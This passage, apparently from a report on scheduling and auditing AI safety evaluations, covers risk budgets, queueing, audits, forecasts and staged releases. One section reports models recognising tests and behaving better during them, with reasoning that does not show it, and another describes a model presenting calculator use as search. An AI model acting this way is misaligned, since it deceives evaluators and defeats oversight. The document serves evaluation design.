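Two features of release scheduling make these results less discouraging. Evaluation capacity is usually replenished weekly, and *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) proves that a constant share is possible when the budget grows at least in proportion to time. Triage also gives the scheduler some idea of a test's value in advance. Immorlica and colleagues note that a learner that sees every action's outcome before choosing can obtain a logarithmic guarantee, even against the planner who changes actions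 at will. Triage estimates are much less accurate than seeing the outcomes themselves.

In all these results the learner stays within its budget, and what it loses is value.

### An opponent who controls the risk

A long-run limit on risk causes a different difficulty. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) study a player who wants a high average reward but must keep an average penalty below a limit. They prove that, in general, the player cannot do as well as someone who knew in advance how often the opponent would choose each action.

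Their counterexample is a small game, shown below with their numbers but relabeled as release decisions. The scheduler must choose before it knows what kind of week it faces.

| Scheduler's choice | Calm week | Dangerous week |
|---|---|---|
| Release widely | value 1, risk 1 below the limit | value 1, risk 1 above the limit |
| Restrict | value 0, risk 1 below the limit | value −1, risk 1 below the limit |

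If half the weeks are dangerous, a planner with hindsight releases widely every week. The calm weeks make up for the dangerous ones, and the average value is 1.

The opponent can prevent the scheduler from matching this. It sends dangerous weeks until the scheduler has released widely in at most three quarters of all weeks so far. The scheduler must eventually slow down this much, because otherwise it would break the risk limit. The opponent then sends calm weeks until exactly half of all weeks have been dangerous. A scheduler with hindsight would have earned an average of 1 over these weeks, but the actual scheduler has restricted releases in at least an eighth of them and so has averaged at most 7/8. The opponent then repeats the process, so the scheduler never permanently catches up.

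Mannor and colleagues also find the most that any strategy can guarantee when there is one limit. In this game, it is 1 minus the fraction of dangerous weeks. If half the weeks are dangerous, the guarantee is 0.5, half of what a strategy chosen in hindsight would achieve.

Here too, the scheduler loses value but stays within the risk limit. It can do so only because restricting releases always keeps risk low enough, just as holding a release adds nothing to the risk account, whatever requests arrive. If every available action could exceed the limit, the opponent could also force the scheduler over it.

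The impossibility depends on the opponent controlling how much risk a release adds. If that risk is fixed and the opponent controls only the release's value, the scheduler can match the best steady mix of actions that respects the limit. A company could fix the recorded risk by assigning an amount to each type of release at the start of the year. But the guarantee would then cover only the recorded risk, and requesters would have a reason to look for releases whose true risk exceeded the assigned amount.

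Later work gets positive results by changing the benchmark or limiting the opponent's powers. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparison plan to meet its budget over shorter windows, so a calm year can't offset a dangerous one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a safety rule that the learner doesn't know but can estimate from experience. Its algorithm uses cautious estimates of safety and optimistic estimates of value. With high probability it satisfies the rule in every round, and when the rule is linear its regret is of order √*T*. However, the unknown rule has to belong to a known family, and the rule for a new kind of dangerous capability may not.

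### Looking a few weeks ahead

Neely's benchmark is a planner who sees one block of weeks in advance and must meet the limits in each block. It avoids these impossibility results because it is easier to match. Suppose the ten tests are split into five for each half of the quarter. A planner who sees each half in advance, but can't carry tests over, runs five early and five late. This earns 5 of a possible 10 if nothing follows, and 30 of a possible 50 if the valuable requests come. A company can match this without foresight by running five tests in each half.

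Neely says that coming close to this planner doesn't imply the best possible competitive ratio. A planner that looks further ahead does better, but coming close to it takes a larger *V*, which leads to a longer backlog and more delay.

Safety may also suffer temporarily. The risk debt stays below a fixed ceiling if holding a release adds no risk. But when the safest available action only just meets the budget, Neely's general theorem guarantees only that the debt grows no faster than the square root of the elapsed time. The average excess over the budget still shrinks, but at that rate the elapsed time must quadruple for the excess to halve.

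An older method, which Neely describes for networks with fixed capacity, delays work to gain foresight. The scheduler collects everything that arrives during one block of time, works out the best plan for that batch, and carries it out during the next block. This performs nearly as well as planning with knowledge of the arrivals one block ahead. A company that planned its testing in monthly batches would get a similar benefit, but each request could wait up to a month longer.

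### Bursts of limited size

The worst case is much milder if there is a limit on how much work can arrive at once. Adversarial queueing theory often assumes such a limit, called a leaky bucket. For example, the company might have 10 teams and receive at most 30 + 10*t* team-weeks of work in any period of *t* weeks, in whatever pattern an opponent chooses.

If, at any given moment, *t* weeks have passed since the teams last had nothing to do, at most 30 + 10*t* team-weeks of work have arrived in that time, and the teams have completed 10*t*. At most 30 team-weeks remain, which take three weeks to finish. If the teams work in order of arrival, every request therefore gets its verdict within three weeks of arriving.

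This holds even at a load of 1, where random arrivals would make the average wait grow indefinitely. Random arrivals eventually produce a run of busy weeks that exceeds any fixed burst limit, and the leaky bucket rules out such runs.

The order of work affects the worst case more than it did the averages. If the company tests the smallest requests first and small requests keep arriving at 10 team-weeks a week, a major request may wait forever. Reducing the steady allowance from 10 to 9 prevents this. As long as the teams are never idle while work is waiting, they must then run out of work at least once every 30 weeks, so every request is finished within 30 weeks, whatever the order.

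A company can enforce the limit by giving requesters a shared allowance that refills by 10 team-weeks a week, up to a maximum of 30. If three major requests of 16 team-weeks each arrive on the same day when the allowance is full, the first enters the queue immediately, the second waits about a day to enter, and the third waits 1.8 weeks. The three-week guarantee starts only when a request enters the queue. Some of the waiting therefore happens before the guarantee applies, where it may be less visible, so the company should report the waits both before and after requests enter the queue.

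Work sent to specialists needs its own limit. Two biology teams can clear their work within three weeks if no more than 6 + 2*t* team-weeks of it arrives in any period of *t* weeks. Retests must count toward the limit too, or retests after a series of failures could exceed it without any new submissions.

The calculation also assumes that all ten teams keep working and can share a large request. A two-week halt can add up to 20 team-weeks to the backlog, raising the longest wait from three weeks to five. If requests continue to use the full allowance, the extra backlog never clears. Neely cites an example from adversarial queueing in which varying capacity makes the competitive ratio much worse than logarithmic, even for a network with a single link.

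A burst limit protects only against delay, and a hard gate can make use of it without weakening any test.

### Requesters who respond to the rules

A product team may work around a review because it has a launch date and believes its model is harmless. No published study appears to measure how often this happens inside AI developers, so the following cases are possibilities that the rules create.

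The easiest way to avoid full tests is to split a large change into small ones. Suppose any release with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe needs full tests. A team whose change has an 8% chance could divide it into four updates of about 2% each and avoid full tests altogether. Relative assessments have the same weakness if evaluators compare each version only with the one before. Ten updates that each improve a capability by 3% add up to a 34% improvement, though each step seems small. Evaluators should therefore compare each update with the last version that had full tests, and add up the estimated risk of all updates since then.

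A team can also claim a lower risk tier. In the running example, calling a medium request minor cuts its evaluation from 4 team-weeks to 0.25. Teams are equally tempted to exaggerate urgency under the c-mu rule, which gives priority to requests with a high cost of delay. If every team does this, the ranking may favor those that exaggerate most. Evaluators should set the tier themselves, using evidence such as training compute and early test scores, and someone outside the product team should estimate the cost of delay.

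If reviewers cut corners under pressure, a team with a doubtful model does best to submit it in the busiest week. Drift-plus-penalty with a risk budget creates the same incentive, because a long testing queue raises the score for releasing without tests. A team can also gain by submitting a risky model after a quiet period, because the risk debt is then low. A submission allowance limits bunching before launch dates, and a cap on the risk of each release limits what a team can gain from timing.

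Finally, teams can press for exceptions. Frequent exceptions turn a hard gate into a risk budget without a limit. A company shouldn't permit exceptions for the most severe harms. If it permits them for other harms, it should record each one in the risk account as an untested release and name the person who approved it.

### Random audits

Evaluators can't verify every claim, but they can check some at random and penalise false ones. The prospect of a check is meant to change what people submit, which is not the purpose of random testing for learning.

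Suppose a team can get its verdict three weeks sooner by falsely claiming a lower tier. Evaluators audit one claim in five before release, and a team they catch returns to the normal process with an additional delay. The team gains three weeks with probability 0.8, so the additional delay must be at least 12 weeks to cancel the expected gain from lying (0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12). If evaluators audit half the claims, three weeks is enough. These figures assume that an audit always detects a false claim and never flags a true one. For a team that builds safeguards, requiring full tests on its next few requests would be a better penalty than delay, since delay would leave users without the fix.

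*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) analyses a similar problem mathematically. In each round, several participants report how much they value a single resource, and a planner gives it to whoever reports the highest value. The planner may then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. Participants can't pay for the resource, and the planner doesn't know how their true values are distributed. The closest equivalent in safety evaluation is a weekly testing slot that goes to the team with the most urgent request.

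The simplest mechanism audits each winner with probability *p* and permanently excludes anyone it catches lying. A lie gains at most one slot, worth no more than 1, but risks everything the team expects to win later. A team therefore tells the truth if *p* times its expected future winnings is at least 1. With *K* teams and *T* rounds, the planner makes *p* × *T* audits on average, and the total value lost is at most

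*K* × (*K* − 1)/*p*.

With five teams and one slot a week for five years, auditing half the winners takes 130 audits and limits the loss to 40, out of a possible 260. Auditing one in ten takes only 26 audits but raises the limit to 200, which is a very weak guarantee.

A fixed audit rate checks teams with much to lose more often than necessary and fails to deter teams with little to lose. A team that expects few future slots, perhaps because its project is ending, has little reason to fear exclusion. The improved mechanism therefore audits a team more often as its future winnings shrink. It estimates how often each team would win and lets the other teams flag an estimate that looks biased. Dai and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most *K*² in some equilibrium, regardless of the number of rounds, while the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

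That result is striking for very long games but offers little to a company with a few teams. Suppose each of five teams wins a fifth of the slots, and at least one team always values a slot at 0.5 or more. Under the mechanism's formula, the planner must then audit every winner whenever 1,040 or fewer rounds remain, which is 20 years of weekly slots. The practical lesson is to audit most closely the teams that have the least to lose.

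Permanent exclusion would also be hard to carry out, since a company is unlikely to bar its flagship team from evaluation forever. If it didn't follow through, the threat would no longer be a deterrent. Dai and colleagues extend their results to audits that are noisy or that participants can distort. However, the work is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried the mechanism on release requests.

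Their audits happen after the planner has allocated the resource. That may be acceptable when the only loss is a testing slot, but an audit of a risk claim should come before release, while the company can still withhold the model.

### Committing to a testing policy first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other side observes it before responding. In the security version, a defender with limited resources chooses the probability of protecting each target, and an attacker then picks the most attractive target. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which targets are protected on a given day.

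*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to assign evaluators to areas such as coding, medicine and law. The games would determine how much attention each area gets, and evaluators would then use ordinary methods such as red-teaming within that area.

For example, suppose a model has a fault in biology that would do harm of 10 and one in cybersecurity that would do harm of 4. Evaluators have time for one thorough campaign, which will find and fix the fault in whichever area they choose. If they test biology with probability *b*, an attacker expects to do harm of 10 × (1 − *b*) through biology or 4 × *b* through cybersecurity. The best policy makes the two equal, which gives a *b* of 71%. The last column shows the expected harm if there is no attacker and one of the two faults, each equally likely, comes to light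 by accident:

| Policy | Expected harm with an attacker | Expected harm by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Always test biology | 4 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 3.5 |
| Test biology 71% of the time | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Choosing the test area at random helps against an attacker, who would otherwise exploit the untested area. But it does worse than always testing biology when faults cause harm by accident, so a company that treats every risk as an attack will misdirect some of its testing. A company that randomises also has to keep the draw secret until the requester can no longer change the model, because a team that knows the next campaign will test cybersecurity can neglect biology.

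Security agencies have used such games. Kim and colleagues list the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. For AI evaluation, they offer a research agenda without experiments. An airport has a known set of places to patrol, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators would also need to estimate rare, extreme harms, account for reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes, and learn how attackers behave from very little data.

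*Efficient Resource Allocation under Adversary Attacks* (Davoodi and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a method that learns where attacks are likely and moves defensive resources there. The method did well in simulations. Despite the title, the modelled adversary doesn't respond to the defences. Each target's chance of attack is unknown but never changes, and the proof of convergence relies on this. An attacker who watched the defences move and switched targets would break that assumption.

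As with the lottery for learning, evaluators should randomize only the testing that goes beyond what the rules require. In the biology and cybersecurity example, even the best policy against an attacker leaves the more harmful fault untested 29% of the time.

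## Unsafe releases that are discovered late or never

Random audits make it harder to hide a risk, but evaluators can also misjudge a risk that nobody is hiding. The virtual queue limits the total of the risk estimates that a company enters in it. If a model with a recorded risk of 0.5% is in fact unsafe, that total stays the same whether or not anyone finds out. The true number of unsafe releases depends on how accurate the estimates are and how quickly the company notices its mistakes.

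### Forecasts compared with results

OpenAI has compared some of its forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with the rate in real conversations after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Their forecast was the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies.

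OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it usually did better where rates changed by half or more.

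These conditions favoured forecasting because the researchers could count misbehaviour in hundreds of thousands of replies. A risk account requires an estimate of the chance that a whole release is unsafe. There are far fewer cases to learn from, so its errors are probably larger.

Risk estimates that are right on average can still be too low for the models a scheduler uses them to release. Suppose 20 models each have a 2% chance of being unsafe, but evaluators estimate 1% for half of them and 3% for the rest. If the company exempts from testing only the models with estimates below 2% and releases them, it releases the ten models whose risk the evaluators underestimated. It then records an expected 0.1 unsafe releases among them, when the true figure is 0.2. Random tests on exempted models would reveal this bias, but only slowly.

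### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it acts on that recognition. But in one set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

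Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal this awareness. According to a forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Mythos behaved as if it knew it was being tested, but its reasoning showed no sign of this.

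A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a model would normally fail in a fraction *q* of trials, recognises a fraction *d* of tests, and cuts its failure rate by a fraction *e* when it does, evaluators will see a failure rate of

*q* × (1 − *d* × *e*).

If *q* is 2% and *d* and *e* are both 90%, the failure rate in tests is 0.38%, which raises the chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure from 0.2% to 32%. Making the tests harder to recognise would help more than running more trials of the same kind.

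deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes drawing the test cases from real use. An auditor secretly chooses a random set of interactions, publishes an encrypted record of the choice in advance, and judges those interactions afterwards. The model can't behave better on the audited cases, because nothing distinguishes them from the others. However, it must already be in use, so this method suits a restricted release better than a decision about whether to release at all.

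Simulated conversations avoid that problem but miss rare faults. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Evaluators still need targeted tests for rare and severe dangers, but models can easily recognise many of these tests.

### Ten releases with one blind spot

Because companies reuse tests, the same mistake can affect many releases. Suppose ten models each have a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing their tests. The outcome depends heavily on whether the misses are independent or all come from one blind spot in the tests:

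| | Independent misses | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one unsafe release | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are unsafe | practically zero | 1% |
| Expected number of unsafe releases | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both cases count the same under a limit on the average number of unsafe releases. A company that looked only at the chance of any unsafe release would even prefer the shared blind spot. But ten unsafe models at once may do much more damage than ten spread over several years, since an attacker who finds a way to misuse one can misuse all of them the same way. The company would also have no safe recent version to go back to.

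If two test suites have independent blind spots, using each for half of the ten models cuts the chance that all ten are unsafe to 0.01%. The expected number of unsafe models is still 0.1. Running both suites on every model would lower that number too, but it would use more evaluation capacity.

Correlation also changes what a company should do when it discovers an unsafe release. The other nine models are no more suspect than before if misses are independent, but all nine are unsafe if the misses come from a shared blind spot. The company should therefore retest the models that passed the same tests, starting with those that rely on reused results. If the nine were medium requests in the running example, full retests would take 36 team-weeks, or 36 weeks with one team-week to spare each week. A department that runs at 90% of capacity would need to delay new releases to finish sooner.

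### Learning from observed errors

Some rules correct themselves when they make too many errors, whatever caused them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for forecasts that give a range, such as tomorrow's volatility of a share price. The forecaster wants the range to miss the true value in a chosen share of cases, say 10%. A number called the level controls the width of the range, with a lower level giving a wider one. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

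new level = level + step × (target − error),

where the error is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. A miss therefore widens the next range, and a run of successes slowly narrows it.

The rule keeps the average error close to the target over *T* forecasts, whatever the data do:

|average error − target| ≤ (max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + step) / (*T* × step).

The proof resembles the one for the virtual queue. If the level falls below zero, the range includes every possible value and can't miss, so the level rises. If it goes above one, the range is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays within one step of the interval from zero to one. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses can't move far from its target.

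To apply this to releases, let the level set how readily the company approves a model, with a hold on everything when the level is zero or below. An error is an unsafe release, and a hold can't produce one. The same proof then gives

errors ≤ target × *T* + (starting level + step)/step.

With a target of 1%, a starting level of 0.01 and a step of 0.1, the company in the running example would make at most 2.73 + 1.1 = 3.83 errors in its 273 requests a year, so no more than three. The method stays within this limit by halting approvals after an error. One unsafe release lowers the level from 0.01 to −0.089, and the company then holds about 90 requests, or 17 weeks of arrivals, before it approves anything again. A smaller step would lower the level less after each error but would allow more errors at the start.

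*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rule to control mobile phone networks. The system predicts how an action, such as an energy-saving measure, will affect the network and permits it only if the whole range of likely outcomes is safe. It then measures the real outcome and adjusts the range. In the experiments, false approvals occurred at about a tenth of the allowed rate or less, and the energy-saving program achieved roughly 40% of the savings possible with perfect foresight. Even there, feedback wasn't always reliable, and one base station reported that it had carried out a command when nothing had changed.

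A limit on the long-run average error rate also permits clusters of errors. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that must keep faulty answers below 5% of those its medical model gives, where an early run of failures is already a breach. The paper's method uses e-processes to limit the share of faulty answers at every moment, with high probability and within a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. But it counts only the faults that an automatic checker detects, such as a wrong dosage, which can be judged immediately. No comparable check can establish that a newly released model is safe.

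### Faults found late, or never traced

A fault in a released model may surface only after months of use. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that if feedback takes at most *d* rounds to arrive, the gap between the average error and the target can grow by (*d* + 1)/*T*. A company can repeat the same mistake until the feedback arrives. If faults in the running example took six months to surface, *d* would be about 136, so the limit would allow 137 additional unsafe releases. That is half of a year's requests, so the guarantee would be too weak to be useful for many years.

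Short delays do much less damage. In one bound from *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), raising the longest delay from one round to five increases the main term by about a third.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, argue that a delay should be judged against how long old information stays relevant. If a company changes its training methods every four months and discovers faults after six, it will be correcting for models it no longer makes. In their simulations, the ratio of these two times predicted performance well for one kind of changing data and less well for others.

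A common way to handle delayed feedback is to run several copies of the rule in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. This requires a known upper limit on the delay, as *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) points out, and there is no such limit when a fault is never discovered.

If the company counts undiscovered faults as successes, the rule loosens when it should tighten. For example, if people discover one unsafe release in four, a rule that holds the discovered rate at 1% allows a true rate of 4%, while the company's records show it meeting its target. The discovery rate may also fall over time, for instance because attackers get better at hiding what they do, which would make the company's results appear to improve.

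Wang and Simeone's remedy is to follow a random selection of cases and give the errors found there more weight. If a company closely monitors one release in four, chosen at random, it should count each fault it finds as four. Their method works with a fixed number of monitoring slots, *K*, each of which stays occupied until the outcome arrives or the company stops watching. The gap then shrinks at a rate of

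(*d*/*T*)^(*K*/(*K* + 1)).

If the longest delay is 100 rounds and there are 10,000 decisions, the gap, ignoring constants, is 10 percentage points with one slot, 2.5 with four, and 1 with unlimited slots. Four slots therefore give most of the benefit of unlimited slots. However, the company in the running example would need nearly 37 years to make 10,000 decisions. The correction also assumes that monitoring reveals the fault, so it can't account for faults that stay hidden even from people looking for them.

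Some harms are discovered but never traced to a release. A criminal may use several companies' models for one attack, and investigators may never learn which of them helped. Even within one company, an attack may succeed because of the model, the filter or a tool connected to both. If investigators blame the wrong one, the company will tighten its tests for the wrong type of release request. The company can reduce this problem by recording which model and safeguards handled each interaction, as far as users' privacy allows.

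### When minor faults set the rule

A rule updated from past errors will mostly reflect common faults, which are often minor. Suppose a company discovers ten minor faults a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that causes 10,000 units. Each source adds 10 units a year to expected harm. If the chance of the severe release doubles, total expected harm rises by half, but in any given year the company will almost certainly still see only the ten minor faults, so it will have no new evidence for updating the rule.

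Weighting faults by severity doesn't solve this. The method that Wang and Simeone study accepts any measure of loss between 0 and 1, so the company could count the worst harm as 1 and a minor fault as 0.0001. But the one-year bound in the earlier example allows an excess of 1.1 over the target, which is enough to include one worst-case disaster. The company would also be slow to react to minor faults, because each one would barely move the level.

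If the company keeps a separate account for each type of harm, as described earlier, it can use feedback rules only for the types that are common enough to learn from. For rarer types, near misses are more informative than completed harms. The company could count attempts at serious misuse that got past one safeguard before another stopped them, though near misses predict disasters only if both have similar causes.

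### Limiting the share of wrong approvals

A company can also limit wrong approvals without any feedback after release by using online false-discovery control. In a series of statistical tests, this method limits the share of positive findings that are false. Here, a positive finding is a verdict that a model is safe enough to release.

If every model is tested at the same 5% error limit and 20 unsafe models come up for testing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Halving the limit for each new model, starting at 2.5%, keeps the chance of any wrong approval below 5% however many models arrive, as it does for repaired models, but each model then needs more trials than the last. If the threshold is a 1% failure rate and a model passes only if it has no failures, the tenth model would need 988 clean trials, compared with 299 at the original 5% limit.

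deVadoss compares halving with alpha-investing, which keeps an account of permitted error. Alpha-investing lets approvals continue through a long series of tests, but its guarantee is weaker than the one from halving. If evaluators test a model at an error limit of 2% and don't approve it, they deduct 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. If they approve it, they add up to 0.05. They must stop testing when the account runs out. The method guarantees that

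expected wrong approvals / (expected approvals + 0.95) ≤ 5%.

On average, about five in 100 approvals can therefore be wrong. That may be tolerable for small faults, but it is far too many for models that could help someone build a weapon. As with a risk budget per release, approvals of harmless fine-tunes could also lower the average error rate enough to allow the approval of a doubtful flagship model, unless the rate is calculated separately for each level of risk.

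Late discovery doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the account depends only on the tests and verdicts. This also means the method cannot detect that its tests are failing. Delayed verdicts are easier to handle, because a company that evaluates several models at once can deduct an amount for each from the account when testing starts and return it on approval. If a verdict never arrives, the deduction stands and the model remains unapproved.

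The method requires each test's error limit to hold regardless of earlier test results. A model that recognises tests can violate this condition, and so can a shared blind spot, because one wrong approval then makes another more likely. deVadoss tested the proposals on artificial data, without language models.

### An experiment with staged upgrades

If pre-release tests will always miss something, a company can release in stages and watch for problems. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated robot arm that learns new versions of three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill, they prepared six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones. Of the faulty ones, two were incompatible with the existing software, two required wider permissions, two behaved worse, and two made it harder to recover from failure.

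In the staged system, each upgrade first went through checks for these four kinds of fault. It then ran in a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment, and in a "shadow" stage, where it received the same live inputs as the old version but had no control over the arm. Monitoring continued after activation, and the system could restore the old version. Qin and colleagues compared this with installing every upgrade immediately and with never upgrading. The results for the last of six rounds, averaged over 15 runs, were:

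| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The first checks stopped six of the eight faulty upgrades for each skill and none of the harmless ones. Of the two that got through, one raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just below the detection threshold of 0.05. The other lowered a recovery score from 0.82 to 0.76, which was within the permitted range. The shadow stage or later monitoring caught both. Of all detected regressions, 40% appeared only in the shadow stage. Sandbox tests missed every case in which an upgrade kept retrying an action under live timing.

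The safety result is impressive, with no unsafe activations in 15 runs, but it is still compatible with unsafe activations in up to 18% of runs. The researchers also planted the faults themselves and designed the checks for those four kinds, so the experiment provides little evidence about unexpected faults. They describe the setup as having five runs and eight rounds, which doesn't match the 15 runs and six rounds in the main results.

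Qin and colleagues say staging preserved most of the benefit of upgrading, but by these averages it kept only about a quarter of the improvement in completed tasks. The results varied so much between runs that the true share is uncertain.

For a language model, the shadow stage would mean running the new version on copies of real requests while users see only the old version's answers. OpenAI's simulation does nearly the same thing with recorded conversations. The shadow stage takes computing time, and someone has to judge the answers, which adds work for the evaluators.

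### How much a rollback can undo

A staged release limits harm by exposing fewer people before the company discovers a fault. Suppose an unsafe model causes an average of one serious incident per million users per week, and the company has 10 million users. After the first incident, the company takes two weeks to trace the cause and withdraw the model. If everyone gets the model at once, about 21 incidents will occur, counting the first one and ten more in each of the two weeks.

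A four-week first stage changes this as follows, if the company releases the model to everyone when no incident occurs:

| Users in the first stage | Chance of an incident during the stage | Expected incidents before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 33% | 14.5 |

The smaller stage does much worse despite looking more cautious, because two times in three it ends before anything has gone wrong. With 1% of users, the stage would have to last 40 weeks to have the same chance of revealing the fault. The early users must also resemble the later ones. For example, a month with trusted partners is unlikely to show what criminals would do with the model.

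Withdrawing an unsafe release may not solve the problem. In the robot experiment, about 20% of rollbacks failed to restore a safe working state after conditions changed. Restoring the old version also helps only if that version is safe, and it may not be if it passed the same flawed tests.

Withdrawing a model cannot undo some harms. It doesn't take back instructions that a user has already copied, or repair a power station that an attacker has damaged. If one incident could kill thousands of people, the company should not wait for an incident to find the fault. It has to rely on evidence from before release, and if that evidence is weak, holding the release is safer than starting with a small first stage.

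Published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) create the same difficulty even for lesser harms. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't retrieve the copies, add a better filter to them or see how people use them. If the company first offers the model only through its own servers for a while, it can still withdraw the model during that period. But users can't alter the weights on those servers, so evaluators have to test separately what someone could do by removing the safeguards or training the model further. The hosted period also needs to be as long as faults usually take to surface, so four weeks would be too short if most faults appear after six months.
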